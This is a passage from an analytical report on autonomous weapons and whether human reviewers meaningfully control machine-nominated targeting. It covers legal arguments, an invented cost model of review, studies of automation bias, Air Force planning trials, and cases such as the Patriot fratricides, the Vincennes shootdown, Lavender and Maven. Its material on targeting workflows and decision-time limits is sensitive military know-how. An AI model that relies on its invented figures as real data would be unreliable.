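Haines's argument concerns current technology, so it might not apply to better technology. Asaro separates whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from whether it should make them at all. He holds that the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the harm an attack would do to people. He also holds that only people can carry out this duty, because a machine would not be deliberating even if it always reached the correct answer.

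One can accept this and still deny that the deliberation must happen at the last moment. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on how to conduct attacks, places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The American directive, as the Mitchell Institute (2024) quotes it, likewise requires the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to take care and obey the law of war. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation. On this account, a commander who exercises prior control has already made the judgement the law requires.

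The same article of the Protocol makes this reply harder to defend, because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An officer who sees a column of soldiers raise a white flag must also stop. If this duty applies only when someone is watching, a force could avoid it by arranging not to look. The planner's defender has to argue that the commander should not have launched the weapon where people were likely to surrender.

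Much also depends on what counts as one attack. If a ninety-minute search is a single attack, one careful judgement at the start may cover it, but if each strike is a separate attack, someone has to judge each one. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not settle this question. The planner's reply is most convincing where the relevant facts will not change, as with a radar on an empty hill, and least convincing with people, who can stop being lawful targets within seconds.

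### Arkin's more lawful machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that violated either. He argues that robots could obey the law better than soldiers, partly because they can be sacrificed. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether someone in a doorway is armed may shoot to save himself. A robot could move closer and hold its fire until it was shot at. Heyns, who opposes delegating the decision, acknowledges that if machines did comply better than people, there might be a duty to use them.

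More recently, Deptula argues in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that well-designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators can make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive. Heller (2023) adds that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and reasons well.

Asaro answers that counting violations by each side misses the moral question of whether a machine should make the decision. He also doubts that anyone can program the laws of war, because unlike the fixed rules of chess, they need interpretation, and turning them into something a computer can apply changes what they require. Filler says that Arkin's side mistakes consistency for morality, since a machine without a desire for revenge also cannot recognize mercy. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that removing anger and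 fear does not necessarily make killing more humane, citing the systematic violence of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide.

Arkin could reply that his governor would forbid genocide. But much of the advantage he describes comes from having no soldier at the scene, which is also true of a remotely operated robot. Its operator is in no danger and can let the enemy shoot first. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, said in 2011 that remote-controlled weapons might allow greater precautions because their users often have time to choose a target carefully. A force could also require both the governor and a human to approve each shot. Arkin's claim is therefore a better argument for keeping frightened soldiers away from the scene than for removing the human from the loop. It supports removing the human only if the communications link has failed or the operator causes more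 mistakes than he prevents.

### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, describes such a mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

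Ramos concludes that in close ground combat a human must still decide when to use lethal force, because soldiers have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He grants that software might have prevented his own mistake by combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

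The incident shows that a trained officer with good support can make a considered decision and still be wrong, but it is not evidence that a machine would have done worse. All his information pointed the same way, so a machine given the same reports might well have fired too. He did not catch the error using his own judgement, and he suggests better information from a machine as the remedy.

The case is stronger evidence about responsibility. Ramos accepted responsibility at once, and he can explain why he gave the order. A commander who had launched an autonomous weapon could also have accepted responsibility, but he might not have been able to explain why it struck that location.

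### Banning some weapons and limiting others

Many opponents of autonomous weapons do not ask for human approval of every attack. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present, and only if a person can supervise them and switch them off in time. In a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) also asks for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

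The Holy See's November paper calls for both a moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons and a clear ban on those that select people as targets or are likely to cause accidental casualties, according to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish-language report on the paper. The Holy See also wants human control to keep working when communications deteriorate, and it does not count nominal supervision as control if events move too fast for anyone to intervene.

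The Red Cross's distinction between people and objects fits badly with the dignity argument, because a machine that sinks a missile boat kills the crew without anyone considering their case. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes that some arguments of principle lead to particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control. Someone who fully accepts the dignity argument should therefore side with Asaro.

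The legal argument better explains the Red Cross's distinction between people and objects as targets. A missile boat usually remains a military target whatever its crew are doing, so a commander can judge its status in advance. A man with a rifle may be fighting, then wounded, then a prisoner within a minute. The distinction is imperfect because a boat's crew can surrender too, but a boat's status changes less easily than a person's.

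### The strait without a pilot's approval

Asaro would not let the four uncrewed aircraft attack once the enemy has jammed the link, because the commander has named a type of boat and a stretch of water, but nobody has considered any particular boat or the people aboard it. The aircraft would have to circle or fly home, even if their record were better than the pilot's. If the crewed aircraft carries weapons, the pilot could still attack a boat he can see and identify.

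Sparrow's 2007 argument does not clearly forbid the attack. If the aircraft run fixed software with a known error rate, the commander can be held responsible for sending them, much as he would be for an artillery barrage.

The Red Cross would also keep the aircraft from attacking, but its objection depends on the circumstances. It could accept a missile boat as a type of target, and the commander has limited the area and the time. But ferries and fishing boats are using the same water, and the jamming prevents anyone from stopping the aircraft. If the navy had cleared the strait of civilian vessels and the pilot could still send a single command to stop, the Red Cross's limits might allow the attack. Asaro would still require the pilot to decide on each boat.

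## Whether the human improves the machine's decisions

Asaro would have a person decide each use of force even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Many others defend human approval because they expect the person to prevent wrong attacks, and evidence can support or refute that expectation. A reviewer who stops attacks on fishing boats will also stop some attacks on missile boats, so his value depends on how often he does each and on how bad it is to attack a fishing boat or spare a missile boat.

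### A model of review

The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A machine nominates targets, of which a share *p* are lawful. A reviewer approves or refuses each one. He stops an unlawful attack with probability *c*, and wrongly stops a lawful one with probability *e*. An unlawful attack costs *L* and a missed target costs *M*, measured in the same unit. For each nomination, he saves (1 − *p*)*cL* on average and loses *peM*, so review pays if

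(1 − *p*)*cL* > *peM*.

Suppose the human wrongly refuses one lawful target in 20 (*e* = 0.05). The table gives the smallest *L* at which he is worth having, first if he catches half the unlawful attacks and then if he catches only a tenth because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

| Share of nominations that are lawful | Reviewer catches half (*c* = 0.5) | Reviewer catches a tenth (*c* = 0.1) |
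|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.90 | 0.9*M* | 4.5*M* |
| *p* = 0.99 | 9.9*M* | 49.5*M* |

Of 1,000 nominations from the weaker machine, 100 are unlawful. The reviewer who catches half of these stops 50 unlawful attacks and 45 lawful ones, which is worthwhile unless a missed target is worse than an unlawful attack. The better machine makes only 10 unlawful nominations. The same reviewer stops five of them and about 50 lawful attacks, so he misses ten targets for each unlawful attack he prevents. He is as skilled as before, but the better machine leaves him fewer errors to catch and more correct nominations to refuse by accident. If he also comes to trust the machine too much, he misses 50 targets for each unlawful attack he prevents.

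A reviewer is useful when his *c* is high compared with his *e*. One who tossed a coin over every nomination would stop half the unlawful attacks but also half the lawful ones, and would help only if the machine were so bad that attacking nothing would be better. The invented operator who earlier refused 80 of 100 wrong vessels and only 20 of 900 missile boats was far better at telling them apart. She would be worth having even if an unlawful attack were only a little more than a quarter as bad as a missed target.

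Experiments cannot determine the values of *L* and *M*. *M* depends on the target, since a missed missile boat may sink a ship an hour later, while an ammunition depot will probably still be there tomorrow. *L* depends on who is in the wrong vessel and how much a commander values their lives relative to those of his own crews. Two officers could therefore agree about every error rate and still disagree about keeping the reviewer. Someone who thinks no number of missed targets can justify an unlawful killing will keep any reviewer who ever prevents one. But missing a target can also lead to civilian deaths, for instance if the missile boat later hits a ferry.

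The model leaves out the harm caused by delay. It also assumes that a reviewer can only refuse what the machine proposes, but some crews can do more than that.

### People and machines deciding together

The largest body of evidence comes from civilian experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

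The average combines two opposite results. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research group ran the same experiment on two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the team 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the team 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. If that is right, a targeting reviewer is most useful while he is still better than the software, and makes the decisions worse once it surpasses him.

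In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer, much as a targeting reviewer does. Showing the person an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference. Teams did worst on tasks that require choosing among fixed options, and approving or refusing a target is such a task.

These experiments mostly used older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and again found that teams beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35).

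The second of these figures is much less certain, because it comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons in which researchers also tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The most useful finding for armed forces, though tentative, is that teams that divided the task between the person and the AI came closer to synergy than teams in which both did all of it.

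People and machines can, however, do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard planning program advised a language model, which advised a person deciding how much stock to order. Averaged over three test cases, this chain scored about 10 percent better than the best result without collaboration between person and model. Ordering stock is very different from choosing targets, but the result shows that a person can improve the decisions of a good machine.

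These averages also don't apply directly to weapons, because experiments that measure accuracy count every mistake alike. In the model, the better machine makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 when it works alone. With the reviewer who catches half, five unlawful attacks remain and about 50 lawful ones don't happen, for a total of about 55 mistakes. An experiment would show a clear loss of accuracy, even though the reviewer prevented half the unlawful attacks. Whether the team is worse than the machine alone again depends on *L* and *M*.

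### How often people follow wrong advice

Two related experiments tested people on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an initial answer, and in most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that the source was either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

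People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Since changing an answer is sometimes correct, these figures measure how willing people were to follow advice, and only indirectly how often it misled them.

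*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey on the same task. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

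Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. In a further analysis limited to wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These rates are more relevant to a targeting reviewer, whose *c* depends on what he does when the machine is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a far bigger problem than automation bias. I doubt this figure because it seems to be based on nearly every easier trial with AI advice, even those where a cadet was already right, received correct advice and had nothing to change. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such trials, and the paper reports 516.

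The difference between cadets and the public is still encouraging. Cadets also behaved more like good reviewers, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with the public's 52 percent, and they took the survey three years later. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for practice scores and background in AI, but people who choose a military academy may differ in ways the survey did not cover.

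Real reviewers also face a harder test than the cadets did. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer normally sees the machine's nomination first. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which should have kept the cadets alert. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, *c* is likely to fall as *p* rises. A more accurate machine would then leave its reviewer fewer errors to catch and make him worse at catching them, so a force can move from the top left of the table to the bottom right without anyone deciding to weaken the review.

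### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has tested software on more realistic tasks in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials, in which companies build planning tools and military staff tackle simulated battle problems. In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, crews with the software competed against crews without it at matching aircraft and weapons to targets.

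In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general involved in the trial said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. It might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future, though he expected engineers to make the software account for such things.

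Anyone who has worked with infrared weapons would catch the mistake about the cloud, but the force needs a person to catch it only until an engineer adds a weather check. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent.

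Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. In practice he would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the software would already have done most of the selection.

In the third trial, that autumn, staff and software had to draw up whole courses of action, such as how to protect a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, 97 percent of them valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were valid.

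The gap is large, but the comparison put the people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people, unlike computers, forgot. The company behind the winning tool had also reworked all the data so that its software could read it. Drawing up courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. The headline also compares the best of several tools with the staff's typical performance.

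The most important comparison here is between the best tool's plans before and after a person checked them, but neither account of the trials gives the number that were valid after checking. The second trial compared people with and without software, and the third compared software with people. One lieutenant called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good base to build on, which suggests that she improved them. But with a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, she could also have made a good plan worse.

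### Dogfights flown by software

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with a simulated gun fight between an experienced F-16 pilot and a program written by a small company, Heron Systems. The program won all five rounds. The simulation gave it its opponent's exact position, which no sensor could guarantee in a real fight, and it took head-on shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practise.

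DARPA and the Air Force then put such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the fights, but DARPA did not announce who won. Kendall's 2024 flight was in the same aircraft. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let a program from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, including against another real Gripen. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

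These flights show how quickly machines are taking over the role that Scharre calls the essential operator. They provide almost no evidence about whether a human reviewer improves the machine's decisions, because people had already settled which aircraft was the enemy. A program could win every dogfight and still be unable to tell a bomber from an airliner. The Gripen trial is the most interesting here because the pilot gave up flying but kept the decision to fire. Whether he would have had a real decision to make in combat depends on what he could see that the program could not, and on how long he had after its signal.

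Pilots can also be too suspicious of a machine. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, one pilot switched off the software before it could help him because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Two ways to shoot down the wrong aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and technical failures that began with errors in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognizing friendly aircraft. Units also habitually relied on the automatic settings.

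The Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado had classified it as an Iraqi radar-homing missile. The system did nearly everything by itself, but a person still had to decide to launch. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* argues that the crew lacked the information to doubt the system competently. A Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the Patriots had been given too much autonomy. That is fair, but the crew did have to approve the launch, and that power was useless to them. Their *c* for this kind of mistake was close to zero because they were checking the machine's conclusion against the machine's own data. Even a crew taught to be more sceptical would have needed another source of information, such as a line to someone who knew where the Tornado was.

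The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of people trusting a machine too little. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

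E-International Relations calls the same event a failure of the interaction between human and machine, and the details give that reading some support. The Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on what the crew told him and never saw the correct data.

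The Vincennes also falls outside the model, because the crew picked the target themselves and attacked it against the system's evidence, rather than reviewing a target that a machine had nominated. A reviewer who can only refuse a machine's nominations cannot make that mistake. A force that wants human judgment as a safeguard could therefore let people stop attacks at any time, but require agreement from the machine or a second person before they start one that the data does not support. The force would miss targets whenever the data was wrong.

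### Lavender and the war with Iran

Six unnamed intelligence officers were the source of the reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system, without time to verify them. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, nearly every number is disputed, including 20 seconds to consider a recommendation, an error rate of 10 percent and a list of 37,000 people.

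The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems are designed to help human analysts, not replace them, and that the published figures were "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

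This correction does not make the review stronger. If a commander accepts less certain matches, the software produces more names and a larger share of them are wrong. By choosing the threshold, he sets *p* and decides how many wrong names he will tolerate for each right one across the whole list. That choice has already been made when an officer reviews a single name. If the disputed figures of 10 percent and 37,000 were both right, the list would contain about 3,700 wrong names, and someone who spent 20 seconds checking each name against the same database would find few of them. If the figures are wrong, the army could show it by publishing how often its officers rejected a name and what they found when they did.

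American forces relied on similar software, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues write that before the Iran war, 20 people using it at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. They cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran. Information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

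All of this evidence is about speed, and it does not show how many nominations those commanders refused or how many of the targets they approved were wrong. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each of them has far more to check unless the software does most of the checking. The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab is evidence against Maven only if an investigation traces the mistake to it, because people made fatal targeting errors long before they had such software.

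### When the reviewer is there in name only

A person at the end of an automated process may provide only the appearance of control. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that rules which simply require a human in the loop do not account for how working with a machine changes that person's behaviour, and that they draw attention away from earlier choices, such as how people prepared the data. She adds that automation bias gets worse under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

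*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. The paper is mostly about civilian systems. European data-protection law, for example, gives people certain rights only when a decision is based solely on automated processing, which encourages organizations to put a person somewhere in the process. The Pentagon's lighter rules for semi-autonomous weapons create a similar incentive, because a weapon can qualify for them even if its operator accepts everything the software suggests.

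Wilson and colleagues would ask what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. In a targeting cell, how often the reviewer refuses is limited evidence, because it doesn't show whether the refusals were correct. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer refuses one nomination in 100 on average, but so does someone who refuses one in 100 at random to look conscientious. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that an operator who never contradicts the software has become part of a minotaur, but the software may have made no errors that month.

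Airport security uses a better method, in which software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag and supervisors record whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could do the same during exercises, or with nominations that it blocks from reaching a weapon. The share of planted errors that a reviewer refuses is an estimate of *c*, and the share of genuine targets that he refuses is an estimate of *e*. If the two are about equal, he adds only delay. The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a hospital with a red cross on its roof may still miss a trawler that looks like a missile boat.

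More time helps a reviewer only if he can use it to learn something new. The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by an ally's software. Officers he has never met have spent 16 hours building the case, and his legal adviser has 30 seconds to comment. Ten minutes would help if he could call someone who had watched the building, but if he had only the same screen to consult, he could do little more than reread the recommendation.

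The best check that The Cove suggests is therefore for the legal officer to ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The article also proposes that the operator read out the software's confidence score and the commander acknowledge it. This would make people pay attention, but in the 2024 meta-analysis such scores did not improve decisions. The article also proposes a second approver for the riskier strikes. If either of two reviewers could stop an attack, and each had the same error rates as the one in the model and erred independently, then in 1,000 nominations from the better machine they would stop seven or eight of the 10 unlawful attacks instead of five, but also about 97 lawful ones instead of 50. If both look at the same screen, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the second will catch fewer of the unlawful attacks that the first missed.

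The pilot over the strait is in a much better position than the imagined commander because he can look out of the cockpit. The four uncrewed aircraft may classify a boat from its radar return and shape, while he sees men hauling in nets. He may be worse than the software at identifying boats overall but still be worth having for the cases where he sees something the sensors miss.

Reviewers would also do better with fewer cases. Suppose the better machine marks 50 of its 1,000 nominations as doubtful, and these include eight of the 10 unlawful ones. A reviewer who sees only those 50, with the same error rates as before, stops four unlawful attacks and about two lawful ones, instead of five and about 50. He also has 20 times as long for each case. This kind of division of labour did better in the 2026 meta-analysis. It fails if the machine assigns high confidence to wrong nominations, as it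 may well do when an enemy has disguised a target. In this example, nobody reviews the two unlawful nominations that the machine did not mark.

Reviewers have to be trained on the particular machine they use. The survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a little general knowledge of AI can make people more trusting, so an introductory course might do harm. A reviewer needs practice on cases where this software has failed, preferably giving his own answer before he sees the machine's. He also needs to know when engineers update it, because the new version may fail on different cases, and The Cove suggests flagging recommendations from a recently changed model. Annett and Giordano think passive monitoring is not enough, even when the supervisor can intervene, and want commanders to enforce points at which someone must stop and review. Such a stop is useful if the reviewer has information to base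 a refusal on and can refuse without harming his career.

Some forces won't be able to give a human reviewer enough information or time to check the machine's target nominations. The communications link may carry only the machine's label for each target, or the nominations may come too fast. In that case, the commander should limit the weapon's targets, area and duration as tightly as he would if there were no reviewer.

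## Whether speed, numbers and jamming leave room for a human

Speed, numbers and jamming can each stop a reviewer from correcting a machine's error, but they remove the human at different steps. People who expect the human to disappear often treat them as one problem. Speed mostly threatens approval, because a missile may arrive before the reviewer can respond. Large numbers of machines use up the attention that makes approval worth having, as when forty other targets are waiting for an answer. Once the enemy has jammed the radio, the reviewer can no longer veto an attack or approve one that wasn't approved before the link failed.

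### How much time there is to decide

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, argues that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine did not. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he says that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". He is comparing one step of a computation with the work of a whole headquarters. Human control can't have taken hours on the test flight that NPR watched, where his company's own pilot picked out a moving car on a screen and locked the drone onto it. Even a drone that decides in a microsecond needs about 17 seconds to fly the last 500 metres at 30 metres per second.

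A fairer comparison starts from the threat. If sensors detect it at distance *d* and it approaches at speed *v*, the time left for a decision is

*T* = *d*/*v* − *a* − *b*,

where *a* is the time the system needs to track the object and *b* is how long before impact the defender must fire. The cases below use round, invented figures, with 18 seconds for *a* and *b* together.

| Task | Assumed distance and speed | Time to decide |
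|---|---|---|
| Ship against a slower missile | 25 km, 250 m/s | 82 seconds |
| Ship against a fast missile | 25 km, 800 m/s | 13 seconds |
| Base against a small drone | 1 km, 30 m/s | 15 seconds |
| City against a long-range attack drone | 20 km, 50 m/s | 6 minutes |
| Fighter against an approaching fighter | 80 km, 600 m/s combined | 2 minutes |
| Convoy against a missile boat | 20 km, 20 m/s | 16 minutes |
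| Planned strike on a depot | Not approaching | Hours or days |

The fighter pilot has less time than this, because each side wants to shoot long before the aircraft meet. The convoy also has less time if the boat can fire from a distance.

How long a person needs depends on what they have to decide. The F-15E crew that spared the church in Serbia had about nine seconds between getting a clear picture and steering the weapon away, and they were already watching the target. Thirteen seconds may be enough to confirm that one fast object is a missile and that no friendly aircraft is near it. C-RAM operators make a similar check on mortar rounds. But if eight of the slower missiles arrive together, the defending crew has about ten seconds for each, and with eight fast ones it has less than two, which is too short for anyone to approve each shot in any useful sense.

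The speed of air combat is a reason to automate the shot, but not the choice of target. A gun may be on target for only a fraction of a second, so software can aim and fire it. The pilot doesn't need to decide again at that moment whether the other aircraft is an enemy, because he can decide that while it is still far away.

Tasks that are too fast for a human to approve are mostly defensive, because the attacker picks the moment and usually has time to think before launching. Exceptions include striking a rocket launcher that fires and drives off within a few minutes. In a planned strike, most of the hours go into gathering evidence and obtaining permission. Better software can shorten both, but nothing about the target requires removing the human from the decision.

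Even where a person cannot approve each shot, they can usually switch the system on and off, as a ship's crew does with its defensive gun. This works well if attacks come with some warning and last a few minutes. A base that small drones may attack at any hour has to leave its guns in automatic mode for days, so the person who switched them on may be asleep when they fire.

Hyperwar, in which machines everywhere fight too fast for people to keep up, therefore describes a few of these tasks well, but not the response to the missile boats approaching the convoy.

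### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one operator can run, which they call *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Each machine then takes up a share *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of the operator's attention, and the number of machines that would use up all of it is

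machines per operator = (*IT* + *NT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

With an *NT* of 120 seconds and an *IT* of 30 seconds, each machine takes a fifth of the operator's attention, so one person can run five. If an intervention takes only 10 seconds, one person can run 13. The pilot over the strait, with four aircraft and 30 seconds per intervention, would spend 80 percent of his attention on them and have 20 percent left for flying his own plane.

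Having one operator handle 13 machines instead of five is probably pure gain if the operator is only steering them. But if the operator is approving targets, the 20 seconds saved are the time they would have spent checking the target. A force can therefore make its operators look more productive while their approval means less and less.

Olsen and Goodrich themselves give several reasons why the real number is lower than the formula's. Each extra machine gives the operator more to remember, so *IT* grows with the size of the team. Operators who distrust a machine step in before they need to, which shortens *NT*. Some tasks also need fewer robots than the operator could control; reaching two targets, for example, does not take nine robots. Olsen and Goodrich add that a designer can lengthen *NT* just by making the robot slower. Letting a weapon fly longer before it has to report would be equivalent,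 and would improve the ratio while weakening supervision.

Studies disagree about how far the formula misleads. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved, and the gap widens as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches nearly the opposite result: in its mathematics and simulations, the largest team a person can manage always equals or exceeds fan-out. This is probably because robots whose needs vary leave the operator with idle moments, which a few extra robots can fill, though a robot then sometimes has to wait.

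A delay matters little when a robot is surveying a field. But suppose an enemy column comes out of a wood and 13 drones, each with an *IT* of 10 seconds, all find a possible target at once. The operator reaches the last drone after two minutes. Attacks rarely come at a steady rate, so an operator who can handle the average workload can still fall behind.

People who suddenly take over machines may also do worse than people who had them from the start. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to say what colour it had been. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight, people did worse than when they had already been watching a swarm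 of the larger size. An operator who takes over a wounded colleague's drones faces a similar jump. The result is only suggestive, though, because the participants were online volunteers doing a task that software could mostly do for them.

### What the swarm trials showed

Swarm trials have put one person in charge of far more machines than usual. Military drones still usually have at least one operator each, and American civil rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without special permission, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations. In DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person commanded a mixed swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots in mock towns.

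According to Oregon State University, the commanders picked a tactic for the swarm and made small adjustments rather than steering the robots, and they reported their workload and stress every ten minutes. The university's Julie Adams, who led the workload study, compares them to a quarterback choosing a play. The study, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), is the best evidence that large ratios of robots to humans are possible.

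IEEE Spectrum reports that the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time in one demanding exercise of several days. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that their workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", though for a few minutes at a time. These accounts can both be true, since 3 percent of ten hours is 18 minutes, which could be six spells of three minutes each. For a force that relies on human approval, the timing of those spells matters more. They probably come when a lot happens at once, which is also when a weapon is most likely to propose a target.

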